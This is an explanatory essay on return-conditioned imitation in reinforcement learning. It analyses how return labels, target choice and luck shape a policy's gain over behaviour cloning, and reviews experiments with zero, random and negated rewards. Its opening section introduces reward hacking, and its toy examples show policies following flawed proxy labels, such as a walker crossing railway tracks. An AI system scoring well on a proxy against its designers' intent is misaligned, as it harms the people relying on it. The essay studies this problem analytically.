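# Does Return-Conditioned Imitation Avoid the Need for a Specified Reward?

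## What is return-conditioned imitation, and where does a reward enter it?

Return-conditioned imitation trains a system to act by copying recorded behaviour, where each recording is labelled with a number for how well it turned out. After training, an operator supplies a high number as an extra input, and the system produces the kind of behaviour that went with high numbers in the recordings. Several groups published versions of it from 2019 onwards as an alternative approach within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing sequences of actions under a numerical reward. The training itself is supervised learning, which fits outputs to known examples and is also used to build image classifiers.

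The method is of interest beyond engineering because of the value specification problem, which is the difficulty of stating what we want so that a system that scores well on the statement also does what we want. A designer who writes down a reward usually writes down a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of true value (how good an outcome is by the standard the designers care about). A system can then score well on the proxy in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. If a system could learn good behaviour by imitation, and even do better than the average demonstrator, perhaps nobody would need to write down a reward. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what doing without a reward means, which is easier to settle after seeing how the algorithm works.

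### A small example

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced their version with the task of finding the shortest path through a network of points. A miniature of that task is enough for the definitions. A walker starts at junction A and has to reach a goal G, with junctions B and C in between. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation; here the actions are moves to a neighbouring junction. The reward is a number that follows each action, and in this task it is −1 for every move until the walker arrives. A trajectory is one recorded episode of states and actions, its return is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go at a given step is the part of that sum still to come. Suppose somebody has recorded three walks:

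| Recorded walk | Return | Return-to-go at each junction before the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, G | −2 | A: −2; C: −1 |
| A, B, C, G | −3 | A: −3; B: −2; C: −1 |
| A, B, A, B, C, G | −5 | A: −5; B: −4; A: −3; B: −2; C: −1 |

Behaviour cloning is supervised imitation of all the recorded actions, with no return labels. The recordings contain four departures from A, three towards B and one towards C, so a cloned policy goes from A to B three times in four. At B it turns back to A one time in three. Its average return is −3⅓, the same as the average of the three recordings. The clone reproduces the demonstrator distribution, meaning the distribution of behaviour in the training data, and so takes detours as often as the recordings do. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says cloning leaves performance "fully reliant on the quality of the dataset".

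Now suppose the policy's input includes the return-to-go as well as the junction. Only one of the four departures from A is labeled −2, and it leads to C. Given the input "A, −2", the policy therefore always goes to C, and from there to the goal. By imitation, it achieves a return of −2, which is better than the average of the recordings. The policy also learns from the other recordings, since the correct imitation for the input "A, −3" is a move to B.

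### From labels to actions

The procedure begins with bookkeeping. For every step $t$ of every trajectory, one adds up the rewards from that step to the end, step $T$:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

This number is the return label of the step. (More loosely, a return label is any number attached to a trajectory, or to a step in it, that stands for how good the outcome was.) Training then fits a policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, to predict the recorded action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$ up to that point and the label. The loss to minimise is the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions over the dataset $\mathcal D$:

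$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{(h_t,\hat R_t,a_t)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,\hat R_t)\big]$$

For continuous actions such as motor forces, Chen and colleagues instead used the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Without $\hat R_t$, the formula is the behaviour cloning loss. The label appears only as an input, to the right of the bar, and the loss does not favour large labels over small ones. By this measure, a policy that reproduces the five-move walk when given −5 does as well as one that reproduces the two-move walk when given −2.

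Compare reward maximisation, the search for the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard objective as

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Here the reward is the thing to push up, over all the policies the search can reach.

With only a handful of states and actions, return-conditioned imitation can be done by counting, without a neural network. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) takes all recorded segments that begin in the given state and earn the given return in the given time, and defines the probability of an action as the fraction of them that start with that action. But most combinations of state, return and time never occur in the recordings. For example,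 no recorded segment leaves A with the label −1, so the table has no entry there, while a network will produce some answer by generalising from neighbouring entries.

A network can ignore the return label, in which case it is just a behaviour clone. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they simply appended the desired return to the state description, so they turned to designs in which the label multiplies signals inside the network.

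After training, the operator chooses a target return, the label value that the policy should match. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal trained model as a family of policies with one member for each target, and choosing the target amounts to picking the member. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and the operator's program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step:

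$$\hat R_{t+1}=\hat R_t-r_t$$

In the example, the walker starts at A with a target of −2, moves to C and receives −1. The new target is −2 − (−1) = −1, which matches C's label in the recordings. Without the subtraction, the walker would be at C with the label −2, a combination not found in the data. Since subtracting a negative reward raises the target, the target can also rise above any achievable return. Srivastava and colleagues capped it at an estimate of the highest achievable return, though the problem arose in only one of their environments, a simulated moon landing.

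Return-conditioned imitation has two limitations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a target far above anything in the data requires the policy to extrapolate, and the training loss does not constrain what it then does. The second limitation is that a recorded return may depend on luck. If one recorded walker reached G in a single move because a bus happened to stop at A, waiting for a bus is labeled −1, however rarely the bus comes. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that when outcomes involve chance, the recordings show actions that *can* achieve a return, which need not be the best actions for achieving it.

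### What the founding papers proposed

Conventional reinforcement learning methods learn to predict reward from situations and actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead proposed a learner that receives the desired reward and a time limit as a command ("get so much reward within so much time") and outputs the actions. It trains on its own past experience, including accidents, because any stretch of experience is in hindsight a correct example of how to obtain the reward it produced. Srivastava and colleagues tested the method in a companion paper. Their agents surpassed two standard algorithms on a dodging game but lagged behind the standard methods on balancing a double pendulum. For one trained moon-landing agent, desired and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98.

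At about the same time, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed nearly the same algorithm at Berkeley in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. Their agent draws a target return, acts, relabels the result with the return it obtained, retrains on everything in its memory, and raises its targets. They also tried labelling with the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average expected from that state. On fixed datasets from a mediocre policy, the version with advantage labels outperformed the policy that had produced the data. The version with plain return labels performed about as well as behaviour cloning, so supervised learning on labelled data did not reliably outperform the demonstrators.

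Chen and colleagues applied the transformer, the network architecture behind large language models, to this approach, training it to predict the next action in a single sequence of labels, states and actions. They worked in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains on a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. Their results made the approach widely known, though the transformer may not be essential to it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Emmons and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with a small ordinary network and matched its scores on most tasks in a standard set of locomotion simulations.

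These papers disclaim predicting or maximising reward, but none claims to do without it. Schmidhuber writes that his method "does not predict rewards at all. Instead it takes rewards as inputs." Srivastava and colleagues grant that their method "does not formally maximize expected returns", but they add components that steer it towards high returns. Kumar and colleagues treat a poor trajectory as perfect supervision "not for maximizing the reward, but for matching the reward of the given trajectory". They close by hoping to learn near-optimal behaviour "from only high-level reward specification", which would still require a reward.

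The founding papers do claim to remove the need for an expert. Kumar and colleagues observe that ordinary imitation "requires near-optimal expert data", and ask whether supervised learning can work without it. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, "with no expert demonstrations", and obtained paths close to the shortest possible. About 16 per cent of the generated paths occurred nowhere in the data; the model had joined pieces of different walks. Schmidhuber allows a teacher's trajectories into the training set but does not depend on them. In place of good demonstrations, these methods require a reward on every demonstration, good or bad.

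### Where the reward comes in

A reward enters most obviously through the labels, and without them the method becomes behaviour cloning again. A program can compute the labels, a person can assign them after watching the recording, or a reward model, trained on human judgements to predict a score, can supply them. One number per trajectory may be enough. Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of each episode in a simulated hopping task, so every step of a trajectory carried the same label. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, their method's scores on three datasets went from 107.6, 67.6 and 82.7 to 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5. Conservative Q-learning, a leading conventional method, fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to single digits. The label can also be something other than a reward. Schmidhuber describes commands that name a place to reach, in which case the operator has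 to decide which place is worth reaching.

Methods that gather their own data often use reward a second time, to decide which data to keep. Srivastava and colleagues stored only the best trajectories so far, and noted that the trained agent might no longer respond reliably to requests for low returns.

Somebody must also choose the target, which requires knowing which end of the scale is good and roughly how far it extends. Schmidhuber suggests a known upper bound, or twice the highest reward so far. Chen and colleagues used one or five times the best return in the data for Atari games, and mostly expert-level returns for simulated robots. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that the initial target generally lies above the theoretical maximum. A program can also choose the target. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) lists methods in which a network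 predicts a suitable target, and describes them as more practical than choosing by hand. In the shortest-path experiment, the model generated its own targets, and Chen and colleagues weighted them towards short paths. For walks of at most ten moves, this weighting favours a two-move path over a five-move path by a factor of about 58. With these methods the operator no longer has to pick a number, but the rule that picks it still favours high returns.

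A derivation by Kumar and colleagues shows how much rests on this choice. They look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay close to the demonstrators. Closeness here means a limit on the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio, which in turn is how many times likelier a behaviour is under the new policy than under the demonstrators. Write $p_\mu$ for the demonstrators' distribution, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $Z$ for its return. The solution splits into two parts:

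$$p^*(\tau\mid Z)\propto p_\mu(\tau\mid Z),\qquad p^*(Z)\propto p_\mu(Z)\,e^{Z/\beta}$$

Among trajectories with a given return, the best policy copies the demonstrators exactly. It improves on them only by making high returns more frequent, and a smaller positive constant $\beta$ strengthens this effect. Supervised learning trains the policy to copy the demonstrators at each return, and the choice of target return shifts it toward high returns.

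Schmidhuber describes a final stage that removes the target input: a smaller network receives no command and clones only those trials "considered successful". Sorting the trials then requires the judgement of what counts as success that the target previously expressed.

The running subtraction is easier to give up. In the hopping experiment with delayed reward, there was nothing to subtract until the episode was over, and performance suffered little. Schmidhuber sketches a variant that has a memory and receives its command only once, at the start. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues only that the transformer version can drop the past labels from its input and keep the current one. The differences between successive labels are past rewards, which add nothing useful for the decision once the policy has the past observations and actions. Dropping the subtraction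 entirely means the deployed system no longer needs a source of reward while it runs, which matters wherever the labels came from people.

Finally, evaluation is not part of the loss, and the policy can run without being scored. But developers do score it, and they adjust the method based on the results. Chen and colleagues set the target for one simulated robot at half of expert performance because that worked better, which they could only have learned from scored trial runs. The evaluator can use a different measure from the one that produced the labels, and has good reason to. A test that only compares the obtained return with the target checks whether the policy matches its labels, so the policy could do just as well on it if the labels were worthless.

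### What "no explicit reward" could mean

The phrase could mean that nobody has written a reward function defined over all situations. This is true of return-conditioned imitation when people judge finished trajectories and the system runs without the subtraction. It is not true of the benchmark experiments above, where a programmed reward function produced the labels. Labels have to cover only what happened in the recordings, whereas a reward function must also give sensible values for states that no one has visited or imagined, because a search for the highest reward may well end up in them.

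It could also mean that there is no reward maximisation. Srivastava and colleagues can correctly say this of the loss, but it needs qualifying as a description of the whole system, because an operator who always enters the highest plausible target is selecting for reward by other means. The optimisation pressure, meaning how far selection by the proxy moves behaviour away from the demonstrator distribution, depends on the target. It is small for a moderate target that many recordings reached and larger for a target at the edge of the data.

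Return-conditioned imitation does not avoid the need for a specified reward in the strongest sense, which would mean that nobody had supplied a value judgement at all. In the walking example, somebody decided that short walks are better than long ones and put the minus sign in front of the step count. That decision is the policy's only basis for ranking −2 above −5.

Once a value judgement is present, it can be wrong or incomplete in the usual ways. Suppose that the direct way from A to C crosses a railway line, while the way through B uses a footbridge. Whoever commissioned the walker would much prefer the three-move route. But the labels count only moves, so the policy with the target −2 walks across the tracks, faithfully imitating the one recording that did so. Chen and colleagues raise a related worry about deliberate misuse, that "reward design by nefarious actors can potentially generate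 unintended behaviors". A person labelling the three walks by hand could have marked the crossing down without a formula for danger or a list of all railway lines, but only if they had noticed the tracks.

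## Does doing better than the demonstrators depend on the labels?

A sceptic can accept that return-conditioned imitation beats the average demonstrator but argue that the improvement comes entirely from information that somebody put into the return labels, because copying only reproduces what the demonstrators did. On this view, somebody still has to specify what is valuable, through the labels instead of a reward function. A short probability argument supports most of this, but imitation sometimes beats its demonstrators without labels, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

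### What conditioning does to the clone

Take a policy that has learned perfectly, from unlimited recordings, which actions go with which labels. In state $s$ with target $z$, it chooses action $a$ as often as the demonstrators did in those recordings that passed through $s$ and earned $z$ from there. Bayes' rule turns the probability of an action given a label into the probability of the label given the action. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use it to split the ideal policy into two factors. With $\mu$ for the demonstrators' policy, their result is

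$$\pi(a\mid s,z)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\mu(z\mid s,a)}{P_\mu(z\mid s)}$$

Behaviour cloning learns the first factor. The numerator of the fraction is how often the label $z$ followed when the demonstrators took action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator is how often $z$ followed from $s$, whatever action they took. The denominator is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

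We can check this with the walker at junction A. One departure in four went to C, and it was the only one with the label −2. The fraction for C is therefore 1 ÷ ¼ = 4, which raises the probability of going to C from ¼ to 1. For B the numerator is zero, so the probability of going to B falls to 0.

An action that no demonstrator took has zero probability, however good it would have been. The labels affect the policy only through the fraction. If $z$ is equally likely after every action, the fraction is 1 everywhere and the policy is the same as the clone.

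The same formula holds when the label is an outcome, such as reaching a particular place. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues note that such methods "can be implemented without any reference to a reward function", but show that a reward is still present. The numerator equals the action's expected future reward, where the reward in each state is based on how likely that state is to count as the requested outcome. An operator who asks for a place therefore specifies a reward implicitly.

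### The size of the gain

Let $V$ be the true value of a trajectory, and suppose the operator asks for labels of at least some level. Let $I$ be 1 for a recording that passes this level and 0 for one that fails, and let $q$ be the fraction of recordings that pass. If the policy reproduces the passing recordings in their proper proportions, its average true value is

$$\mathbb E[V\mid I=1]=\frac{\mathbb E[V I]}{q}$$

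The clone's average is $\mathbb E[V]$. The covariance of $V$ and $I$ is by definition $\mathbb E[VI]-\mathbb E[V]\,\mathbb E[I]$, and $\mathbb E[I]$ is just $q$. Dividing the covariance by $q$ therefore gives the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbb E[V\mid I=1]-\mathbb E[V]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,I)}{q}$$

The left side is the gain over behaviour cloning. The covariance on the right is positive if valuable trajectories pass more often than poor ones, zero if passing has no linear relation to value, and negative if the poor ones pass more often. So the sign of the gain depends on how the labels correlate with true value, and a better network or longer training cannot change it.

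A nonzero covariance also requires variation in $V$. If all the recorded trajectories were equally good, the covariance would be zero under every possible labelling, so labels could not help. A policy that only reproduces recordings also cannot do better than the best of them. The shortest-path model of Chen and colleagues joined pieces of different walks into new ones, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that return conditioning cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data.

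The identity also applies to a cruder method, which keeps only the fraction of recordings with the highest labels and clones those. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that the two methods' data requirements grow at similar rates.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove a related guarantee in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They start from any reference policy and multiply its action probabilities by a non-negative function that rises with the action's advantage over the average from that state. The new policy then has at least as high an expected return as the old one. A pass mark is the simplest such function, and in their offline experiments they pass every action whose advantage is zero or more. But the guarantee applies to the return they used to calculate the advantage. If that return is a proxy, the guarantee is of improvement on the proxy, and the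 covariance with true value can still have either sign.

### A hundred deliveries

Suppose a courier firm has recorded 100 deliveries. In 50 of them the parcel arrived late but intact, with a true value of 2. In 30 it arrived promptly and intact, with a true value of 6. In the other 20 the courier quickly threw it over the gate and broke it, for a true value of 1. A clone delivers in these three ways in the same proportions, so its average true value is (50 × 2 + 30 × 6 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 3.

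Now give the same recordings different labels, and let the operator always ask for the highest label there is.

| Labels | Deliveries with the highest label | Average true value of the policy | Gain over cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | The 30 prompt, intact ones | 6 | 3 |
| One number for everything | All 100 | 3 | 0 |
| True values in shuffled order | A random 30 | 3 on average | 0 on average |
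| True values with a minus sign | The 20 broken ones | 1 | −2 |
| Speed only | The 20 broken ones | 1 | −2 |

For the first row, $q$ is 0.3 and $\mathbb E[VI]$ is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The covariance is 1.8 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and dividing it by $q$ gives the gain, 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. After a single shuffle, the mean of $V$ where $I = 1$ is usually within a few tenths of the overall mean, which is also 3.

The recordings and the learning method are the same in every row, yet the policy's behaviour ranges from the worst in the data to the best, which illustrates the sceptic's case. The negated labels contain exactly the same information as the correct ones, so an operator who knew about the minus sign could ask for the lowest label and get an average of 6.

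The speed label is the realistic one. Suppose it is 2 for late deliveries, 6 for prompt ones and 9 for broken ones. It then equals the true value for 80 of the 100 deliveries, so most spot checks would find it correct, and it correlates weakly with true value over the whole dataset (about 0.14). But the highest target selects the 20 deliveries whose labels are wrong. If the operator instead asks for at least 6, 50 deliveries pass, with an average true value of 4, so the same flawed label still helps somewhat at a moderate target.

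This arithmetic describes an ideal policy. It assumes that the policy has fitted the conditional distribution and that each return resulted from the actions rather than luck. Both assumptions can fail, so experiments are needed to find out what trained networks do with wrong labels.

### Too little data, and too much luck

Even a network that uses correct labels will fit badly if too few recordings reach the target return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with four states and no randomness in which the better first move is more likely than the worse one only when the target return is above half the task's length. Returns that high are so rare that the number of recordings needed grows tenfold with every two steps added to the task, and is on the order of ten billion at 20 steps.

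Luck is a more serious problem because more data does not fix it. In another example from the same paper, the demonstrators choose a safe action and a gamble equally often. If the safe action always returns 0.9, and the gamble returns 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0, the clone averages 0.5. An operator who asks for a return of 1 gets a policy that always gambles, because every recording with that label was a gamble. That policy averages 0.1. The labels are correct, since each one is the recording's actual return, but copying the gamble does not make it more likely to succeed.

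The covariance identity needs an amendment for such cases. For a single decision, replace the value of the recording by $Q(a)$, the expected value of the action, and replace passing by $p(a)$, the chance of passing after that action:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu\big(Q(a),\,p(a)\big)}{q}$$

In the example, the action more likely to reach 1 has the lower expected value. The covariance is −0.02 and $q$ is 0.05, so the gain is −0.4 and the policy's expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the error as choosing actions with a high upper tail rather than a high expectation.

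In this example, the operator could avoid the problem by asking for 0.9, but in some tasks no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also consider a task where the only possible returns are 0 and 1. Suppose the good action wins 90% of the time and the bad action wins 10% of the time, but the demonstrators choose the good action only 10% of the time and the bad action otherwise. Half the recorded wins then come from each action. A policy conditioned on a win therefore picks the good action half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking the good action would average 0.9.

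That is still much better than the clone, which averages 0.18. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, an action's expected value is its chance of winning, so the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the corresponding result for longer tasks, where the reward is the chance of the requested outcome. But they compare the trained policy with the pooled demonstrators. If the recordings come from specialists who each attempted a different task, pooling them mixes good attempts at one task with attempts at another, and the trained policy can be worse than the specialists. In their example with one state and two tasks, returns fell by about 13 per cent.

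How much luck is tolerable depends on how rare the target is. The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues takes a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and $\alpha$ the smallest share of recordings from any starting state that achieve the target. If the operator subtracts rewards from the target along the way, the average shortfall of the policy against its target is at most

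$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

When chance plays no part, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy hits its target exactly. But if only one recording in a thousand reached the target, a fluke that happens once in a thousand recordings can account for all of those successes, even though it would hardly affect a clone. The benchmark results for return-conditioned imitation come mostly from simulated robots and Atari games, which involve little or no chance, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work with customers or in traffic.

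Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) worked on a remedy in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Their opening example has a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles, one of which can also return 1 but averages −2.5. If demonstrators choose at random, a third of the recordings with return 1 are lucky gambles. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 imitates this mix, so it averages −0.17 however much data it is trained on. Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a recording reached it reveals nothing further about how the environment responded to the actions. The recordings with return 1 don't meet this condition because every gamble among them succeeded.

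The method groups the recordings so that knowing a recording's group does not help predict the environment's responses. It then relabels each recording with its group's average return, so a lucky gamble and an unlucky one get the same label. On a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, the policy trained on these labels won 81 per cent of its games at the best target. The policy trained on plain returns won 57 per cent, and training it on all five million steps instead of 5 per cent of them did not help.

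This experiment is good evidence for the sceptic because Paster and colleagues changed only the labels and kept the recordings, network and training code the same.

### Beating the demonstrators without labels

Evidence on the other side comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, to establish its rating. The first two reached about 1500, well above the highest-rated player in their data. This is a stronger result than beating the average demonstrator, which is all that can be expected from conditioning on a return.

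The models received no ratings or rewards. The game transcripts included the result, which resembles a return label, but it came after the moves, so a model predicting a move could not use it as an input. Nobody conditioned the models on a win either.

The improvement came from how the researchers sampled moves. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likelier moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it has learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the likeliest one. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its demonstrators, provided that they all face the same positions and contribute equally. Its probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected reward is too. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. If weak players blunder in different ways, each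 blunder gets few votes, so the model plays the sound move.

The measurements fit this account. As the temperature of the 1000-rated model fell from 1 to 0.001, the share of its moves that were Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning rose only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, with most of the gain in a small number of positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because those players differ less from one another, and their data show less variety in moves.

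So "entirely" is too strong for imitation in general, though it is right about the gain from conditioning. The vote improves play on Lichess only because nearly everyone there is trying to win and their mistakes differ. It fails when these conditions don't hold. In the walking example, the most common move from A is to B and the most common from B is to C, so a clone at low temperature always takes the three-move route. Its return of −3 is better than the clone's usual −3⅓ because only a minority turned back at B, but it keeps the detour through B because most recorded departures from A took it. In the delivery example, low temperature lowers the return. The most common delivery is late but intact, so the policy is always late and averages 2 instead of 3.

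Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the vote in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a web of facts, simulated experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false claims about them, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. The researchers made the experts' errors independent, and they point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can then reproduce.

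They describe a second route that survives shared errors. People tend to write more about what they know, so correct answers can outnumber wrong ones even if most people would get the question wrong. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a plain imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the recorded answers to $x$ that came from $a$. This closely resembles the covariance that governs the gain from labels, with the amount each expert contributes in place of the pass mark. In their experiments the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Information about quality can therefore reach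 the model through who contributed what, without anybody attaching a label.

Neither route specifies what a system should value. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Chess is an unusually easy case, because the players agree on the aim and a rating measures how well they achieve it. When most demonstrators share a bad habit or care about the wrong thing, a vote makes the policy repeat their mistake more consistently. If 70 couriers in 100 leave parcels out in the rain and the other 30 ring the bell, the low-temperature policy always leaves parcels in the rain. Labels that penalise wet parcels would let an operator ask for the bell-ringing behaviour instead.

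## What happens in experiments when the labels are wrong?

In the delivery example, negating the labels made an ideal policy imitate the worst recordings instead of the best, but trained networks may behave differently. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with useless or misleading ones. The Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues often did as well as it had with the original rewards. This seems to contradict the claim that the labels are why the method improves on its demonstrators.

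### Zeros, noise and negated rewards

Li and colleagues used three kinds of wrong reward: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward negated. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Four of these (ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL) are reward maximisers designed for fixed datasets, and the fifth is the Decision Transformer. Its target was the return of a recording drawn from the top 10 per cent, ranked by whichever reward the data contained. With negated rewards, the target therefore came from one of the worst recordings by the true reward.

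The first set of tasks uses three simulated robots. Episodes end when the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker falls, while the halfcheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. Each robot has five datasets. The "random" recordings come from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one, "medium-replay" from the many policies that preceded the partly trained one in training, and "expert" from a well-trained one. "Medium-expert" mixes the medium and expert recordings. All scores below are based on the true reward, and 100 means expert performance.

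| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 107.2 | 107.7 | 108.5 | 109.0 |
| Walker, random | 1.4 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
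| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.3 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 103.0 | 108.5 | 108.4 | 108.5 | 108.4 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 109.0 | 108.9 | 109.0 | 109.0 |
| Halfcheetah, random | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 35.9 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
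| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

On the remaining dataset, the expert halfcheetah, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards.

Episode lengths show the same pattern. On hopper-medium, the Decision Transformer stayed upright for an average of 630 steps with true rewards and 641, 639 and 633 steps with zero, random and negated ones. A clone lasted 541 steps. On hopper-medium-replay, however, wrong labels shortened the episodes, from 935 steps with true rewards to 742, 836 and 826 with zero, random and negated ones.

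The second set of tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things like opening doors and pressing buttons. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 more with noise added to its actions. The labels made little difference to the Decision Transformer's average success rate, which was 59 per cent with true rewards, 59 per cent with zeros and 60 per cent with negated rewards. Cloning succeeded 71 per cent of the time. On the task of picking objects from a bin, the Decision Transformer never succeeded with any of the three labellings, while cloning succeeded 72 per cent of the time.

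### The zero labels are a clone

When every reward is zero, every return label and the target return are also zero, so the return input is constant and gives the network no information. The "zeros" column therefore shows behaviour cloning with the Decision Transformer's own network. To measure what the labels contribute, it is better to compare the "true rewards" column with this one than with the separate clone.

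By that measure, the labels contributed 23.3 points on hopper-medium-replay and at most 2.4 on any other dataset. Averaged over the fourteen rows, the Decision Transformer beat the separate clone by 12.8 points with true labels and by 10.9 with zeros in their place. So about 85 per cent of the apparent benefit of return conditioning does not come from the return labels.

The source of the 10.9 points is less clear. The clone and the Decision Transformer use different code and networks, and the Decision Transformer takes the last 20 steps as input, while the clone takes only the current state. Squared-error training may also help, because it makes a network output the average of the recorded actions, which removes some of the demonstrators' random noise. This averaging would resemble the majority vote that improved the chess models.

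These results are consistent with the covariance identity, which predicts that constant labels add nothing to a clone of the same kind. But they undermine the common inference that when a Decision Transformer outscores a clone, the conditioning is responsible. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline method on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to measure how much of its score comes from maximising return.

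What still needs explaining is why true labels added so little, and why negated labels did so little harm.

### Value information in the recordings

Li and colleagues mainly studied reward maximisers, some of which did better with wrong rewards than with true ones. On hopper-medium, ATAC scored 84.8 with true rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with negated rewards. Li and colleagues attribute their results to what the datasets contain.

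Offline reward maximisers are usually pessimistic, meaning that they assume a bad outcome wherever the data give no information. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the data's reward labels, which may be wrong. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 otherwise, so the constraint keeps the policy close to what the data cover. The paper calls this a survival instinct. If recordings stop when a robot falls, falling leads outside the data, so a pessimistic algorithm avoids it even when the reward does not depend on falling.

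Whether this helps depends on the recordings. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem is also close to optimal by the true reward. In their small example, an agent on a grid must reach a key and avoid lava. A recording stopped early if the agent touched the lava, and an agent that reached the key was treated as staying there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while the clone failed.

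They then prove that a pessimistic algorithm does well if the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. But they note that the Decision Transformer has no pessimism to adjust. Their proof doesn't cover it, and only the part about the data can apply to it.

Returns computed from random rewards still reflect episode length. A random reward between 0 and 1 averages ½, so the return of a long recording is close to half its length. For 1,000 steps, the total is about 500, with a standard deviation of only 9. In the hopper and walker datasets, the random return is therefore a fairly accurate measure of how long the robot stayed up, and asking for a high one amounts to asking the robot not to fall. In most of these datasets, longer episodes also have higher true returns.

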